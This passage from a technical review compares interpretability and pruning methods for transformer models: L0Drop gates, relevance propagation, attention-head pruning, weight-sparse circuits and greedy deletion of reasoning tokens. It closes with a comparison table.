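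Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so heads must put unused attention somewhere. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified task in which a sequence contains one relevant token, and heads that don't focus on that token have to attend to irrelevant ones. A variant called softmax-1 reduces this by adding 1 to the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than 1. L0Drop's cross-attention has the same form, but adds the number of closed states instead of 1. A gated model therefore has a place for unused attention built in, whereas the models of Ferrando and Costa-jussà had to learn one.

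Sparse attention also produces exact zeros, but they differ from one output step to the next. It would therefore show which encoder states the decoder can use when it generates "nicht", while L0Drop shows which states the decoder can do without at every step. A state that sparse attention blocks at eleven of twelve steps may be essential at the twelfth.

### Credit for the source and for the words already written

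A source-side gate cannot show how much an output word depends on the preceding output. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured this with layer-wise relevance propagation in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*.

The method starts from the score of the model's top choice for the next token and passes credit for it backwards, layer by layer. Its conservation principle requires the total to stay the same throughout:

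score = Σ relevance in the last layer = … = Σ relevance at the inputs.

At each step, the method divides a neuron's relevance among the inputs that contributed to it. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i, then input i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺,

where the plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. For example, take a neuron with a relevance of 0.4 and inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2. Ignoring any bias term, they receive 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

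In a translation model, some of the credit passes from each decoder layer to the encoder through cross-attention, and the rest continues back to the target words already written. The encoder's share then passes back through its layers to the source tokens. No credit is lost, so the shares of the source and the preceding output sum to 1 for every output token, and the source's share is 1 for the first token.

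Other rules also conserve the total, so conservation does not guarantee that a rule divides it correctly. Giving equal weight to positive and negative contributions would assign 0.15, 0.05 and 0.2 in the example, so the input that pushed against the result would get the most credit. Voita and colleagues rejected that version because its heat maps did not show reasonable patterns. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, they used plausibility to choose a method meant to be faithful.

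The main results come from English-French models. The source's share fell as the translation progressed, and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. When Voita and colleagues replaced the preceding output with part of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share fell at every position, even if the replacement was a single token. They connect this drop to hallucination, in which a model produces fluent text that has little to do with the source. Minimum risk training, in which a model is trained on its own translations, kept the source's share higher.

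A gate could not detect this kind of failure, because L0Drop's mask is the same whether the decoder then translates the sentence or ignores it.

Voita and colleagues trained models on between 1 and 30 million sentence pairs and found that, with more data, the models generally relied more on the source and concentrated that reliance on fewer source tokens. The implication for gates is unclear, because greater reliance on the source would tend to keep more of them open, while concentrating it on fewer tokens might let more of them close.

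The balance also changed during training. At first the source's share fell and the model concentrated on fewer tokens, then both trends reversed. In a third stage, the source's share fell again, but slowly. After about 20,000 batches, the model trained on 1 million pairs was already close to its final pattern. L0Drop adds its gates much later in training, when this pattern has probably settled. Measuring the source's share before and after training with gates would show whether gating makes the decoder depend more on its own output.

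Relevance propagation seems to contradict the other methods on punctuation. It assigned the end-of-sentence marker the most relevance of any source token, and assigned the final punctuation mark and the last content word more than most. Voita and colleagues suggest that these tokens help the model keep track of the distance to the end, or of the tone of the sentence.

Part of the disagreement may come from the way they averaged. They divided each source token's credit by the source's total at each output step, before averaging across steps. Suppose the source contributes 80% to one output word and 20% to another, and the end-of-sentence marker supplies 4 percentage points of the first and 10 of the second. The marker accounts for 14% of all source credit, but dividing first gives it 5% at one step and 50% at the other, an average of 27.5%. If the marker matters most when the source matters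 least, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà's results suggest, this calculation exaggerates its role.

Relevance propagation also assigns credit to input tokens, whereas attention and gates operate on encoder states. The encoder may have passed information from the final punctuation mark to other positions, in which case the mark can receive credit even if its own final state is nearly empty. A question mark, for instance, can affect the word order of the whole translation.

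The same distinction suggests a direct test for rerouting. The rule gives no credit to an input of zero, such as a closed state, so any credit that reaches "not" in a gated model while its gate is closed must have passed through the states at other positions. Comparing this amount with the credit that "not" received indirectly in the ordinary model would show whether gating increased rerouting. This would be better evidence than the changes in attention under L0Drop, which show only which positions attend to which.

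Relevance propagation doesn't change the model's weights, so it meets the main condition of the third reading. Voita and colleagues criticise a 2018 method by Ma, Li and Koehn for failing to meet that condition. That method trained a second decoder with the source context masked and compared its predictions with those of the main decoder. But the main decoder may still use the source even if the second can do without it.

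### Gates on attention heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues, including Sennrich and Titov, had already used L0Drop's gates on attention heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). They multiplied each head's output by a hard concrete gate and fine-tuned a trained translation model under an L0 penalty. Each head's gate is the same for all sentences.

Pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads in the English-Russian model lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On film subtitles, whose sentences are much shorter, pruning 44 heads lowered it by 0.25. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder in these experiments so that it could not compensate for the pruned heads, a safeguard that L0Drop lacks.

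They also put gates on all three kinds of attention at once. The complete model, with 48 heads of each kind, scored 29.60 BLEU on the news data. The table shows how far from that score the pruned models were, as well as models trained from scratch with the same arrangement of heads.

| Encoder heads kept | Decoder self-attention heads kept | Cross-attention heads kept | Change in BLEU, pruned | Change in BLEU, from scratch |
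|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 31 | 30 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| 12 | 21 | 25 | −0.24 | −0.65 |
| 8 | 13 | 15 | −0.54 | −1.04 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | −0.70 | −1.19 |

Encoder heads were the easiest to prune, and cross-attention heads were among the hardest. A pruned model also did better than one trained with the same few heads from the start, so its performance depends partly on what the full model learned before pruning.

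The heads that survived pruning longest had recognisable functions. Some pointed to a neighbouring token, and others linked words by grammar, such as a verb and its object. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest tokens in the sentence, and its relevance propagation score was far higher than those of the other heads in that layer. Voita and colleagues found a rare-token head in every model they examined, including an English-German one.

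These heads may explain two of L0Drop's results. A model with every second state closed lost little quality, and heads that point to neighbours are an obvious way to move content from one state to the next. A model that closed the states of rare words also translated fairly well, and a head that points to rare words could have copied information about them to other positions in the first layer. Voita and colleagues did not measure what the heads copy, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, ordinary training already produces the heads that a gated model needs to move information between states.

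Heads can also take over each other's functions. Voita and colleagues found that, as pruning continued, some heads that had attended to neighbouring tokens also began to track grammatical relations. This resembles rerouting and makes a closed gate ambiguous in the same way, because the head may have been useless or another head may now perform its function.

With 17 heads left, the encoder still had every function they had identified, which supports their view that these functions matter most. How many heads a model needs probably depends on the task. In the simplified setting of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, a model could lose all but roughly one head per hidden feature of the data. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work by Nam and colleagues, who learned gates over heads and found that a head's effect can also vary with context. A single gate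 for all sentences would average over such differences.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Pruning can remove individual neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained decoder-only models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then froze each model and looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform a given task.

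Gao and colleagues separate two steps that L0Drop combines. They first train a model to use few connections, which changes how it computes, and then fit a mask to that model without changing it further. The resulting circuit therefore explains the sparse model, and applies to an ordinary model only if both work in the same way. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse models that are linked to an existing one layer by layer, but describe the results as preliminary.

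Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two possible next tokens. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near-perfect performance took a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

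Punctuation is the most important part of the input here because the answer depends on which quotation mark opened the string, and this can't be inferred from the rest of the string. In a translation, by contrast, a comma is often predictable from the words around it. However, the mask doesn't select tokens. It removes the same nodes at every position, so Gao and colleagues had to study the surviving nodes to find out which tokens they respond to.

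They tested the circuits more thoroughly than most studies of masks do. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it. They also used the circuit that tracks nested brackets to predict a mistake. A head in that circuit averages a signal over the whole text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. Very long lists did make the complete model close its brackets wrongly, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than another score on masked inputs would be.

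Gao and colleagues do not claim that their circuits are fully faithful. When they remove a node, they fix it at its average value over the training data. Causal scrubbing, a stricter standard, would let them replace an irrelevant node with any value it takes on real data, and would require values to be interchangeable whenever the explanation gives them the same meaning. Their circuits do not consistently meet this standard. In early experiments, random replacement was much harder to withstand than averaging, though they argue that averaging is more likely to make a circuit look worse than better. They also rescale the pruned model's output scores before measuring its performance, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

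These limits apply more strongly to L0Drop, which has been tested mostly by checking whether BLEU and ROUGE scores drop. The equivalent of causal scrubbing would be to replace each state whose gate is closed with states from other sentences. A decoder trained with gates has only received zeros in those positions, so it would probably fail for reasons unrelated to the mask. The test would suit a frozen model better.

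Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates. For training sparse weights, the gates did slightly worse than keeping only the largest weights, at every level of sparsity. For finding circuits, they did not beat a mask trained with a biased gradient, the kind of shortcut Louizos and colleagues had wanted to avoid. L0Drop's gates may therefore not be the best way to find a small mask, although neither experiment involved encoder states.

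### Deleting tokens one after another

The pruning methods described so far all learn gates or masks by gradient descent, but a direct search needs no such training. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, used a direct search to prune the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer. Their method, greedy pruning, tries deleting each token in turn, removes the one whose deletion lowers the likelihood of the text least, and repeats this on the remaining tokens.

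One-at-a-time deletion tests each token only against the complete text, so it can miss both "yesterday" and "did" as markers of the past tense, because either one still marks the tense when the other is deleted. Greedy pruning would delete one and then retest the other, whose deletion would now do much more damage. L0Drop's training also accounts for such combinations, because the loss depends on all the gates together.

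Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that scores from the complete text became a poor guide to later deletions, while scores updated during pruning predicted them much better. Updating the scores requires more evaluations, however. Testing each of ten tokens once takes ten evaluations, but greedily reducing the text to three tokens takes 49.

In solutions to school mathematics problems, pronouns and other referring expressions were removed first. Arithmetic expressed in words was also removed earlier than average, while equations and mathematical symbols were kept longest. Grammatical filler words were removed at close to the average rate. This only partly matches L0Drop, whose gates close early at function words in general.

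The main version of the method keeps both the remaining reasoning and the answer likely, which may influence the order. The total in its formula includes the log probability of every remaining token, so deleting an improbable token removes a large negative term, such as −2.3 for a token with a probability of 0.1. The method could therefore delete a token because it was hard to predict rather than because the answer didn't need it. Another version, which preserves only the likelihood of the answer, produced a similar order but smaller differences between the types of token.

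That version is more prone to hindsight bias, because the search uses the known answer to decide what to delete. The rankings show how sensitive the likelihood is to deletions, and Singh and Hakkani-Tür do not present them as faithful or causal explanations of the model's computation. The rankings also depend on the scoring model, since a weaker one kept more names and deleted more grammatical words.

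In a further test, Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network that takes the attention a token receives in every head of every layer and predicts the effect of deleting that token. On 1,000 new problems, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the measured effects. Raw attention weights can mislead, as they do at the end of a sentence, but the full pattern across heads evidently contains a lot of information about which tokens matter. The same approach might predict which encoder states a frozen translation model needs, but someone would first have to measure the effect of removing them.

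### The methods compared

The rows below come from different models and tasks, so differences in the last column may reflect the models and tasks as well as the methods. Applying several methods to a single translation model, before and after gates are added, would be a fairer comparison. The table includes DiffMask, which fits a mask to a frozen model, because it is the closest alternative to L0Drop.

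| Method | What it removes or scores | Does it change the model? | Specific to an output word? | Result for punctuation and function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0Drop | Removes encoder states | Yes, all weights | No | Their gates close first |
| DiffMask | Removes input tokens or hidden states | No | Tested on single decisions | Mostly dispensable as input for sentiment, but punctuation matters for question answering |
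| Cross-attention weights | Score encoder states | No | Yes | Final punctuation and the end marker get high weights, but at least one has almost empty values |
| Sparse attention | Removes single attention weights | Yes, it uses a different attention function | Yes | Can differ at every output step |
| Relevance propagation | Scores source tokens and preceding output | No | Yes | The end marker gets the most source credit, and final punctuation more than most tokens |
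| Gates on heads | Remove attention heads | Yes, at least the encoder | No | None, since the gates apply to all tokens |
| Circuit pruning | Removes neurons and channels | Only beforehand, to make it sparse | Yes, a choice between two tokens | Quotation marks and brackets are essential in code |
| Greedy pruning | Removes reasoning tokens | No | No, it scores the whole answer | Pronouns go early, and grammatical fillers at about the average rate |
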